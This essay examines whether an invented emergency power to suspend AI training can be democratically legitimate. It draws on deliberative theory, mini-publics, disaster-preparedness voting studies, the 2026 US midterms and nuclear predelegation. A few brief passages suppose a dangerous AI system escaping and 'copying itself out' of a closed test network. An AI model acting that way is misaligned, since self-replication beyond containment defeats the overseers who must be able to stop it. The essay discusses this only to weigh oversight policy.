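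Habermas's own theory gives a reason to doubt that the public must examine every plan itself (step 4). He divides democratic discussion into two tracks. People notice problems and draw attention to them through newspapers, associations, protests and conversations, while legislatures, agencies and courts turn some of those concerns into law. Most official business is routine and few citizens watch it, which Habermas accepts as long as people outside government can detect trouble and force the institutions to deal with it. If journalists and pressure groups had looked at the Act and found nothing to object to, he might well say that the public had done its part, but an unused power causes no trouble for anyone to detect.

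One can also accept the first four steps and still think that the minister should act (step 5). Nobody would want her to let a dangerous system escape because the government had failed to hold a debate three years earlier. The deliberative argument shows at most that she would act without full democratic authority, and she could still have an overwhelming reason to act. If parliament can still undo the response, she might also try to supply the missing justification afterwards by explaining her decision to parliament and asking for a vote.

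### How much understanding is enough?

People who accept the argument can still make weaker or stronger demands of a government.

| Demand | What the government would have to do before using the Act |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be available | Publish the test, its known errors, the likely cost of a suspension and the main objections, in plain language |
| Citizens must be able to contest the plan | Let people challenge the power before a court or committee while it is still unused |
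| A representative sample must have deliberated | Convene a mini-public and publish its verdict and reasons |
| The wider public must have a real chance to be persuaded | Argue for the power openly, so that people outside parliament take up the question |

A government can easily make its reasons available, and Gutmann and Thompson's conditions for relying on experts show how it could do so for a technical plan. Keeping the plan secret fails to meet even the requirement that reasons be available. But if the government only posts a document on its website, possibly nobody will read it.

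In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it. By this reasoning, an emergency power can make people less free even if no minister ever uses it. Pettit doesn't think tacit consent solves the problem, because almost any government has it. In his view, a power is arbitrary unless the people under it can effectively contest it.

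The Act lets companies go to court, but they may have to wait until the minister has acted. Federal courts in the United States, for example, hear only people whom a law has injured or is about to injure, and a power that has not been used has injured nobody. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the constitutional court to review a law even if it has harmed no one. A similar rule would allow a challenge to the Act as soon as parliament passed it. Politicians would still have to bring the challenge, and they could argue only that the Act was unconstitutional, not that it was unwise.

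The political scientist James Fishkin responds to rational ignorance by having a sample of the public deliberate. In a Deliberative Poll, which he invented, researchers survey a random sample of the public and then bring them together, often for a weekend. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. Fishkin argues that the second set of answers shows what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to think. In one of his examples, support for private pension accounts in Japan fell from 69% to 29% during a 2011 Deliberative Poll. A later section covers how such events change people's judgments of emergency plans.

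Fishkin mostly wants elected governments to take advice from these samples, while Landemore wants randomly chosen citizens to make the laws. Her assemblies would have 150 to about a thousand members, and other citizens could propose topics and comment online. She would also hold referendums on the most important questions, and says in her reply in Mansbridge's symposium that the system would not be legitimate without them. If Landemore's assembly wrote the Act, a national vote might follow, giving the people who had not been chosen a direct say.

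Lafont makes the strongest demand. She thinks a government has to bring the public along, however long that takes, and that even an excellent mini-public cannot substitute for this. She asks that citizens have equal, effective and continuing opportunities to shape what the government decides, and that the majority answer the objections of the people they outvote. She does not require everyone to agree, which would be impossible. For the invented Act, this would mean a public argument in which the government had to respond to people like the charity's director.

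### Is following a mini-public blind deference?

Lafont's best-known criticism of mini-publics is that when they decide for everyone else, they ask the rest of the public for "blind deference". By this she means accepting someone's decisions with no reason to expect them to match what you would decide if you were informed. A voter who tosses a coin to choose between candidates, for example, is deferring blindly.

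Lafont thinks defenders of mini-publics want two incompatible things, which she calls the mirror and the filter. A random sample mirrors the public because its members hold the same range of opinions as everyone else. Deliberation then filters those opinions by replacing first impressions with considered judgments. But once the participants have changed their minds, they no longer mirror the people outside the room, so resemblance is no longer a reason to trust them. And if the reason is that they are now better informed, experts are better informed still.

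Lafont also points out that mini-publics rarely agree. Suppose a hundred people study the Act and vote 62 to 38 to give the minister the power. Both groups heard the same evidence, and a citizen who was not there may not know which one she would have joined. She can read the arguments and decide for herself, but then she is trusting her own judgment instead of the mini-public's. Lafont compares trusting a mini-public with trusting an organization. A person who relies on Oxfam's advice about poverty cannot also rely on the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, so she has to know which one shares her values.

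Fishkin replies that following a mini-public need not be blind, because its members can explain what changed their minds. In Japan, for example, members had realized that private accounts would leave them to bear the risk of a bad investment. He also says that a government has to follow some majority. It can follow ordinary polls, which mostly record reactions to headlines, or the views of a similar sample that has studied the question. If it followed neither, the public would have no influence.

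Lafont claims that a citizen has no more reason to think that the majority of a mini-public shares her values than to think that the minority does. But if a random sample splits 62 to 38, and she knows of nothing that sets her apart from other people, the chance that she would have joined the majority is about 62%. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Robert Goodin (2020) argues that there are many reasonable ways of relying on other people between these extremes. One of his examples is a citizen who favors majority rule because it gives her the best chance of getting her way. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly. The same reasoning seems to apply, at least sometimes, to the majority in a random sample.

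Lafont has two good answers to this. First, many people do know something that sets them apart. An engineer whose job depends on training new systems can guess that she would have been among the 38, and so can someone with an unusual fear of government power. Second, Lafont thinks that agreeing with a decision by chance does not make it your own. Her example is a majority that favors letting scientists edit the genes of human embryos. To accept this view as her own, a person has to know whether the reason is that the practice is harmless or that its benefits outweigh its risks, because each reason commits her to different conclusions about other questions. She can obey without knowing the reason, but Lafont thinks she is then not governing herself.

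Shao Ming Lee's *Empowered Mini-Publics* (2024) defends mini-publics that make binding decisions and argues that Lafont's own proposals fail her test. Fishkin makes a similar complaint. Lafont relies partly on citizens' right to challenge laws in court, but most people will never bring a case, and they must live with the results of other people's cases. She answers that a court must give reasons, which the losing side can use to reopen the argument, and that a prominent case can start a debate among people who have never been to court.

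*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about government by lottery, suggests requiring an elected chamber to consider every bill that a randomly chosen chamber passes, so that the public has time to hear about a bill before it becomes law. For the Act, parliament could provide that time by debating a mini-public's verdict before granting the power.

Because of how she defines blindness, Lafont doesn't object to people delegating decisions, even on questions they know very little about, provided they have some reason to expect that the person deciding shares their aims. So a voter who chose a party because she shares its values may be able to leave many decisions to it, including some she never hears about. This brings Lafont closer to electoral delegation than her critics tend to notice.

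But party loyalty helps only when a party's values predict what it will do. A voter who chose her party for its tax policy can probably guess its position on pensions. She may have no idea whether its ministers would stop AI training after a failed test, because parties have not divided over the question for long enough. Being able to vote the party out later doesn't solve this problem. Lafont observes that people who give a dictator authority over every decision are not living in a democracy just because they can take it back later.

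Most people in this dispute would be glad to see a mini-public examine the Act. Lafont recommends "anticipatory" mini-publics for questions on which the public has no opinion, such as gene editing and international trade agreements. The participants would identify policies that could seriously affect people's well-being or rights and bring them to everyone's attention. If the newspapers then ignored the mini-public's report, Fishkin could say that parliament now knew the public's considered judgment and should act on it. Lafont would disagree, because most of the work of informing the wider public would remain to be done.

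### Deciding before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can think carefully and also act fast if they do the thinking beforehand and practice what they have decided. She is answering the usual argument for leaving emergencies to officials, which is that there is no time to deliberate. She thinks governments use the need for speed to persuade citizens to stop thinking and hand over power.

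One of Scarry's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). When a stranger collapses in the street, a trained bystander doesn't stop to consider how the heart works or how hard to press, because researchers have already worked that out and the bystander has rehearsed it. Scarry sees this habit as a way to act on earlier thinking when there is no time for more, rather than as a substitute for thought.

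She also describes communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, where neighbors agree in advance on who will help whom in a disaster, and Switzerland's system of nuclear shelters. Swiss law has long required shelter space for every resident. The public could refuse the plan because voters had to approve the constitutional basis for civil protection, and they rejected one version in 1957 before accepting another in 1959.

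Scarry's other main example is the clause in the US Constitution that gives Congress the power to declare war. She sees it as a deliberate brake that forces a country to think before it does something terrible. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942, and Scarry connects this decline with nuclear weapons, which allow a president to kill millions of people without asking anyone.

Her examples support different conclusions about the public. CPR, mutual aid and shelters depend on ordinary people, who cannot do their part unless they understand it. A suspension of AI training needs only a minister, some inspectors and the staff of a few companies, and would work just as well if nobody else had heard of the plan. The requirement to declare war is the closest parallel, because a few people decide and everyone bears the consequences. But members of Congress do the deliberating, so a trustee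 theorist could accept that example without conceding that the public must understand anything.

Practice is also most useful when the same kind of emergency happens often. Doctors can compare thousands of cardiac arrests and change CPR instructions when they find a better method, but nobody can do that for an AI capability jump. Scarry's argument still gives a government a good reason to rehearse. If the minister and the companies ran an annual drill, with a pretend failed test and a pretend order, they would probably find mistakes in the plan. Like a renewal vote, the drill would also give reporters something to write about.

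Fossum and Lord reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They think citizens, acting through their representatives, should write the standards for emergency powers during normal times. They also warn against "emergency technocracy", the belief that facts and data can settle what to do in an emergency without any judgment about values and rights. Pitkin's distinction between technical questions and questions of value supports this warning, since a failed test answers only the technical question.

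Planners can also decide in advance how a response will be chosen, and leave the response itself open. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank AI companies and governments by how much of their power they have handed to democratic processes. At one of the higher levels, an organization promises that a stated event will automatically start a process whose result it must obey. Under a law of this kind, a failed test would trigger a mini-public, which would decide whether to suspend training. This avoids asking people to approve a response to an emergency they can only imagine. But a dangerous system might spread before the mini-public reached a decision. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that binding an organization to a poor process is risky, and they list public awareness of the process among the conditions for trusting its results.

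### Would any law pass?

Few people can name more than a handful of the laws that govern them. If a law were legitimate only when the public had examined it, most rules about food labels, bridge inspections and company accounts would be illegitimate. Nearly all laws would fail that standard, so it gives no special reason to worry about emergency powers.

Deliberative theorists can reply that they ask for more public understanding when more is at stake. Lafont says citizens may not need any opinion on low-stakes technical or administrative questions. She is concerned with policies that could damage people's well-being or fundamental rights without their knowing. People also examine ordinary laws, in a sense, by living with them and complaining, but they can't examine an unused power this way.

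This reply requires someone to decide which plans have high stakes, and the officials who want a power are not the best people to do that. Lafont's anticipatory mini-public could decide instead. A hundred people meeting six hours a day for four weekends would have 48 hours, or a little over an hour for each of 40 plans. They would not understand any plan well, but they could probably tell a plan for ordering vaccines from a plan for closing down an industry.

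### Scarce and unequal attention

If a country tried to inform everyone about the Act, an hour of attention from each of 40 million voters would add up to 40 million hours, about as much as 20,000 people work in a year. A hundred people meeting for four weekends would use 4,800 hours. Landemore prefers lotteries to mass meetings partly because most people have to work for a living and lack the time.

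Attention is also unequal. Landemore notes that farmers rarely went to the assembly in ancient Greece, and that the people who volunteer for public consultations today do not resemble the population. An open debate on the Act would attract AI companies, their critics and people with free time. Those who would lose their jobs in a suspension might not hear about the debate. Fishkin calls this general problem a "trilemma", in which a democracy that achieves any two of equality, deliberation and mass participation usually fails at the third.

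Fishkin's most ambitious solution is Deliberation Day, which he proposed with the law professor Bruce Ackerman in 2004. The government would declare a national holiday and pay citizens to spend it discussing public questions in local meetings of about 500 people. Fishkin now suggests holding the meetings online to make them cheaper. A national holiday might suit a general election, but no country is likely to declare one for each contingency plan.

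Lafont prefers to reduce the amount that each person needs to know. She accepts that a complex society has to divide political work, and she doesn't object to shortcuts that help people make up their own minds. She compares mini-publics to newspapers, which improve public discussion even though most readers never write for them. A mini-public could give people the strongest reasons for and against the Act on one page. This would greatly reduce the attention each person needs to give, but attention would still be unequal because the page's readers would still be those who already follow politics.

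### Attention without understanding

A campaign can make a plan well known without helping the public understand it. Pettit worries about this kind of politics, and Lafont discusses an example from Pettit's essay "Depoliticizing Democracy". In an imaginary country, courts give light sentences and crime stays low. Then an offender who could have been in prison commits a horrible crime. Politicians demand harsher sentences, and anyone who defends the old policy looks weak, even if harsher sentences would cost more and prevent no crime. Pettit proposes giving sentencing to a commission that includes experts and a representative group of citizens and is shielded from election campaigns.

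The same thing could happen to the Act. If an AI system caused a frightening accident, voters might demand that the minister stop all training, whatever the test showed. If a long suspension coincided with a recession, a well-funded campaign could persuade them that the power itself was the problem. In both cases most people would have heard of the Act, which a government that cared only about attention could count as success, but few would know what had triggered it.

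Lafont thinks Pettit's remedy makes the problem worse. She points out that in most of Europe, no politician could bring back the death penalty by exploiting one terrible murder, because people there have argued about it and settled their view. In the United States, where the question is still open, such a campaign might work. If a commission takes a question away from the public, people never settle it, and the policy remains vulnerable to the next scandal.

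The example is persuasive about moral questions that people have argued over for generations, but less reassuring about a new technical power. Europeans took more than five years to reach their view of the death penalty, and the arguments did not change every few months, as they may when a technology is improving. Pettit's commission may be the better choice when a plan has to be ready soon, and Lafont's long argument may be the better protection if the plan has to last. A government could do both by letting a commission decide how to apply the test while the public argued about whether the minister should have the power.

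### Equal liberty without the search for truth

Some defenders of democracy reject minimalism but don't believe that deliberation leads to the right answer. In *Procedural Democracy, the Bulwark of Equal Liberty* (2013), the political theorists Maria Paula Saffon and Nadia Urbinati argue that democratic procedures are valuable because they give citizens an equal liberty to take part in making the laws and allow people to continue to disagree.

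Saffon and Urbinati go beyond Schumpeter, whose theory gives voters little to do except choose between teams of leaders. For them, the freedom to object, organize and change a decision is part of what makes the procedure democratic, and citizens have that freedom every day. They also reject the view that democracy is good because it tends to find the truth. If that were its purpose, the people who lost a vote would have been wrong, and anyone with a better method of finding the truth would have a claim to replace the voters.

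Their position suggests a different test for the Act, namely whether every citizen had the same freedom to find out about the power, oppose it and campaign for its repeal. The government would not have to show that citizens understood the Act, or that a mini-public had reached the correct conclusion. A mini-public's verdict would be useful advice, with no special authority over the people who disagreed with it. If few citizens used that freedom, this would not count against the government unless it had made doing so difficult, for instance by adding the power to a 900-page budget bill on the last night before the summer recess.

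## Do elections punish bad planning for events that have not happened?

Minimalists can accept an uninformed public as long as voters punish politicians who plan badly. Posner's car buyers notice when the brakes fail, but people living under a contingency plan may see nothing go wrong for ten years, and by then the officials who wrote it may have retired. Natural disasters give the best evidence on what voters do in the meantime, because governments regularly prepare for floods and hurricanes, and researchers can measure the spending, the damage and the votes.

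### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, followed about 3,100 American counties through the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election, counting relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defenses, fire training and hurricane planning. They also had estimates of the damage from storms, fires and earthquakes.

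Counties that flood often may differ politically from counties that don't, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and allowed for the national mood at each election. They tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when Washington had spent more than usual there.

Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes for the president's party. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and they estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, with an estimate slightly below zero.

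Federal spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Between the three years before the 1988 election and the three years before the 2004 election, relief rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The preparedness figures exclude a new program of fire department grants that was mostly a response to terrorism.

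Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of the neglected spending. In their data, raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. One percent of preparedness spending was about $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the average damage of $47 billion was about $49.4 million, so each dollar saved $7.37. Because projects such as levees last beyond that cycle, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year. The first cycle's saving is then worth about $5 today, the second's about $3.40 and the third's about $2.30, and the total over all cycles is roughly $15.

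People often repeat the $15 figure without its margin of error, which runs from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average over the projects the government funded. Those were probably the most urgent, so the next project would probably save less. The *2024 Climate Resiliency Report* from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, uses a ratio of $6 saved in damage and cleanup for each dollar spent, or $13 with wider economic costs included. Even at $3, preparation saves more than it costs, but voters gave presidents no reason to do more of it.

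Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for this. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one term, so the cause doesn't seem to be that voters fail to credit a president for projects that finish after he leaves office. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which suggests that short memories aren't the cause either. Larger projects, which are easier to notice, did no better than small ones. The clearest pattern was that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward direct payments for preparedness.

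An emergency power over AI resembles the spending that won no votes, since it would protect everyone at once and pay nobody. But Healy and Malhotra studied spending, and the invented Act costs taxpayers almost nothing until a minister uses it. Voters therefore have little reason to resent the Act before then, or to notice if it is badly drafted.

Malhotra, writing on Good Authority, a political science website, blamed the same incentives for how poorly equipped the United States was for a pandemic.

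Voters sometimes react to how the government handled a disaster once it has happened. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that coverage of the bungled early response outweighed the later spending, although the Iraq war and the financial crisis make it hard to say how much Katrina mattered. In Germany, researchers estimate that the government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote by 7 percentage points in affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009.

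Interest in preparation seems to fade as well. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but not by enough to explain the whole drop.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that voters are not indifferent to preparation. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparation. By their count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

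Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged the idea that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust the government also put prevention first. When they repeated the main questions in 2023, after worry about Covid-19 had receded, people still put prevention first.

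Respondents also imagined a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, or had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

Votes on statewide ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness offer a check on actual behavior. Voters passed 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures legislatures put on those ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference is about one measure, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. The result does show that voters don't automatically refuse to pay for preparedness.

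These findings conflict less with Healy and Malhotra's than they seem to. Gilens and colleagues told each respondent what the governor had done, but a real voter in 1996 probably didn't know what the president had spent on flood defenses in her county. This suggests that prevention wins so few votes because it gets little publicity, not because voters are indifferent to it. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment supports this. They told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and those people gave about $5 million more of the budget to preparation, from a baseline of about $44 million. People who had lived through disasters were no more willing than others to invest in preparation. A government that expects an AI accident to teach voters the value of planning may be disappointed, and explaining the plan might work better.

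Politicians who try to respect latent opinion can also misjudge it. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, tells officials that prevention spending is unlikely to cause a backlash if it isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain to constituents what it will prevent.

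### When preparing looks suspicious

Even informed voters might punish preparation if they doubted the politician's motives. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model of fully rational voters who cannot see why a politician spends money. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

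An invented example shows how voters who want prevention could still have reason to reject a minister who spends money on it. Out of 100 ministers, 80 are honest and 20 want to steer contracts to their friends. Half of the honest ministers spend money on prevention, and all of the crooked ones do. Voters can't yet tell whether the spending will work, so they can judge a minister only by whether she spent anything. Of the 60 who spent, 20 are crooked, while all 40 who didn't are honest. Voters who care mainly about honesty will therefore keep a minister who spent nothing, even if they would have liked more prevention, and honest ministers will learn not to spend.

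Some evidence suggests that people think this way. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that voters are less willing to pay for measures against climate disasters if they think policymakers benefit from the decision. But when Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents found it only moderately persuasive, and less persuasive than several other reasons. Suspicion may therefore matter more for some kinds of prevention than for others. It could matter a great deal for the invented Act, which a minister could abuse to help a favored company. If an independent institute applied the test, an honest minister could more easily ask for the power without appearing corrupt.

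### Success that leaves no evidence

The problem so far has been that voters don't see preparation. They would likely notice a drastic response, but they might be unable to tell whether it had been necessary.

In most theories of emergency government, a leader breaks the usual rules to stop a danger that has arrived or is about to, and the people who saw the danger approve afterwards. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that this sequence fails when a government acts on a forecast. If the government succeeds, the disaster never happens, so the public never sees the emergency that would have justified the action.

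The table shows what the public would see after a system failed the institute's test.

| | The system would have caused a disaster | The system was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The minister suspends training | No disaster, and a month of lost work | No disaster, and a month of lost work |
| The minister does nothing | Disaster | No disaster, and no lost work |

A voter can't tell whether a suspension prevented a disaster. Suppose a failed test meant a one in ten chance of disaster. If ten ministers suspended training, all of them would have to defend the lost work, but on average only one would have prevented anything. If ten did nothing, on average nine would look sensible. A minister who thought only about the next election might therefore do nothing, although the country would be foolish to take that risk.

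Slate's paradox also makes it harder for a minister to act first and win parliament's approval afterwards, because members of parliament would be looking at the same table as everyone else. Slate answers with a theory of how governments can legitimately act on foresight, drawn from the Talmud's discussion of preventing a civilization-scale catastrophe.

The paradox is less severe when investigators can study what they stopped. After a suspension, the institute could keep the failed system in its closed network, repeat the test and invite outside engineers to watch. If the system kept copying itself out, voters would have some evidence that the danger was real, but they still would not know what it would have done once it was out. People still argue, for example, about whether the software repairs made before the year 2000 were necessary. Programmers spent years fixing systems that might have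 misread the date, and little went wrong on January 1.

Retrospective voting is therefore weakest where a drastic response would do the most good. A defender of electoral delegation could reply that voters can also choose candidates for what they promise to do about AI. American voters had an unusual opportunity to do that in November 2026.

### What voters said about AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy, but thought its shape was still unclear.

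CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describe exit polls, which survey people who have just voted or are voting early. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, whose founder Brent Buchanan described it at a Newsweek webinar a week after the election. Mills also reports on local ballot measures about data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI.

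| What voters had to answer | What they answered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% said they were a "crucial or major factor" | Crowell & Moring |
| Whether they wanted a data center in their community | Big majorities were against it, nationally and in every Senate battleground | CBS News |
| What drove their vote | 1% said AI, the lowest of the options | Cygnal, in Mills |
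| Which industries Democrats should crack down on | AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies | Cygnal, in Mills |
| Whether to restrict or support data centers locally | Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests | Ballotpedia's count, in Mills |

The 56% and the 1% are compatible. A voter who worried most about prices but also disliked the data center going up outside her town could truthfully call AI and data centers a major factor and still name prices as what drove her vote. An exit poll question about one subject doesn't limit how many subjects voters can call important. Cygnal seems to have asked voters to choose among several subjects, so one that everybody ranked second would get 0%.

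Neither number measures how many votes the issue of AI changed. According to CBS News, most people who opposed data centers backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For those voters, at least, the issue didn't outweigh party.

The ballot measures are better evidence of what people wanted, because voters were deciding on definite proposals and the results had consequences. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Crowell & Moring report that more than 40 measures passed, but they seem to have counted the rejections as approvals. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor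 at the webinar, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. But the 41 local contests are not a random sample of the country, and they probably took place where people were already fighting over a project. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said that some places want the investment and warned against treating the opposition as a national mandate.

### Electricity bills or emergency powers?

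Voters had many reasons for opposing data centers that were unrelated to dangerous AI. They complained about electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and said that nobody works in them. Some wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance. When he explained that the centers support services such as GPS and Netflix, some participants answered that those already worked fine. In an earlier CBS survey, much of the opposition came from concern about effects on the environment and resources, even though more people thought a data center would help local tax revenue than hurt it.

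Other complaints were more directly about AI. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared for careers they had barely started. He thought voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world changing too fast to control. Most voters told the exit pollsters that AI would do more harm than good, and those voters were especially likely to oppose a data center near them. Many voters seem to have wanted somebody to restrain the industry.

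Wanting a crackdown on AI companies is far from authorizing an official to shut down AI systems. A person who asks for one alongside a crackdown on health insurers may be thinking of prices, layoffs or privacy. Someone who votes against a data center to protect her water supply has not considered whether the government should be able to suspend a training run elsewhere. None of the reported questions covered what would trigger a shutdown, who would decide, or what people would give up during one. Nor did any cover the Commerce Department's action less than five months earlier, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

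General attention to AI doesn't fill this gap. The Pew Research Center found that nearly half of Americans said in 2025 that they had heard "a lot" about AI, up from about a quarter in late 2022. Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reported that only 30% of people who took a short quiz correctly identified the AI in all six everyday examples, such as a fitness tracker or a customer service chatbot. People may have learned a good deal since then, but recognizing a chatbot is much easier than knowing who can switch one off in an emergency. A voter could follow every news story about data centers without coming across any mention of a shutdown power.

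### What an election can authorize

Politicians have claimed mandates from election results since at least Andrew Jackson's presidency in the 1830s. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl accepted that winning gives a president the legal right to use the powers of the office, but rejected the claim that it also shows voters support the winner's policies. For most of American history nobody could have known what policies voters favored, because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s. Surveys since then have seldom supported claims of a mandate. One of Dahl's examples was 1980, when Ronald Reagan won just under 51% of the popular vote and his running mate announced that voters had given them several mandates.

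Voters choose a candidate with all her positions, so a win can mislead about support for any one of them. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan in 2026 after building his campaign around opposition to local data centers, and he also called for a pause on AI development. In a hypothetical district of 100 voters, a candidate with the same two positions might win 60 to 40. Of her 60 voters, 45 care mostly about a data center, and only 10 of those also want a pause. The other 15 voted for her because of the pause. If all 40 of her opponent's voters oppose a pause, only 25 of the 100 voters want one, even though she won comfortably on a platform that included it. The result would be the same if all 60 of her voters wanted a pause, so the result alone can't show how much support a pause has.

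A midterm election is even harder to interpret than a presidential one. Voters filled hundreds of separate seats, with no single candidate or platform for the whole country. The presidency was not on the ballot, but a halt would probably come from an executive department, as the June 2026 order did, rather than from anyone elected in November. The president can't run for another term, so voters who dislike how he uses such a power can punish only his party.

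Later research treats mandates mainly as something politicians believe in. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, which commentators widely read as calls for a change of direction. For a limited time after these elections, members of Congress shifted their votes toward the supposed mandate, then returned to their old habits. In *Delivering the People's Message* (2014), Julia Azari found that presidents often talk about mandates when their political position is weak, which is another reason to be suspicious of such talk.

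By this account, the 2026 midterms may well help produce an AI law, whether or not voters asked for one. If enough members of Congress believe the election gave them a mandate, they may support a shutdown power in 2027 that they would have avoided in 2025. They may also rush to pass something before the mood fades, which could leave little time to draft a good trigger.

A strict minimalist could accept such a law, and so could a trustee theorist if members studied it properly, but neither could defend it by saying that voters chose it. Politicians who say so are using the deliberative theorist's standard, which the evidence from November doesn't meet.

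A legislature that wanted voters' approval could ask for it directly. Some American states hold referendums, and one of them could put a shutdown power on the ballot by itself, with its trigger and likely cost in the text. California held a similar vote on floods. In January 2005, experts called the levees of the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August, and in November 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the new levees would not protect. Supporters mentioned Katrina in their argument printed on the ballot.

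## What happened to emergency powers that the public had hardly noticed?

California asked voters directly about an emergency power over its levees, but officials and legislators usually settle such powers among themselves. The table lists six plans from three countries, ordered from the least noticed to the most fiercely debated.

| Plan | Who approved it | Who had examined it before use | What happened |
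|---|---|---|---|
| Advance permission to use nuclear weapons (US, 1956–1959) | President Eisenhower | A few officials and commanders | No commander used it |
| Presidential emergency action documents (US, from the 1950s) | Successive administrations | Officials of the executive branch | No known use by 2022 |
| Pandemic influenza bill (UK, after 2016) | Nobody until 2020, then Parliament in six days | Civil servants | It fed the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
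| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | Congress | Congress and specialists | Decades of sanctions, then tariffs in 2025 |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | Parliament | Parliamentary committees and pressure groups | Ministers did not use it in 2020 |
| Emergency Acts (West Germany, 1968) | Two-thirds of both chambers | Parties, unions, students and the press, for a decade | No government has declared a state of defense |

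### Permission to use nuclear weapons

In the 1950s, a Soviet attack on Washington could have killed the president before he ordered a response. Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this through predelegation, an advance authorization for commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he let air defense forces use them against bombers in late 1956, approved wider guidelines in May 1957, and approved instructions for three senior commanders in late 1959. (The Archive is a research group that presses for the release of government papers.)

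The instructions had most of the provisions a careful drafter would want. Burr (2001), who edited them for the Archive, lists among the triggers a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major assault on American forces abroad. Commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority only until they could reach the president or his successor. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb) reproduces a 1957 draft that limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report any use immediately.

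Commanders could fire at approaching bombers and submarines on their own authority. For other targets, they had to make every effort to consult the president first. If Soviet troops overran American forces in West Germany and nobody in Washington answered, the commander in Europe could use nuclear weapons against the invaders. He could not automatically attack Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

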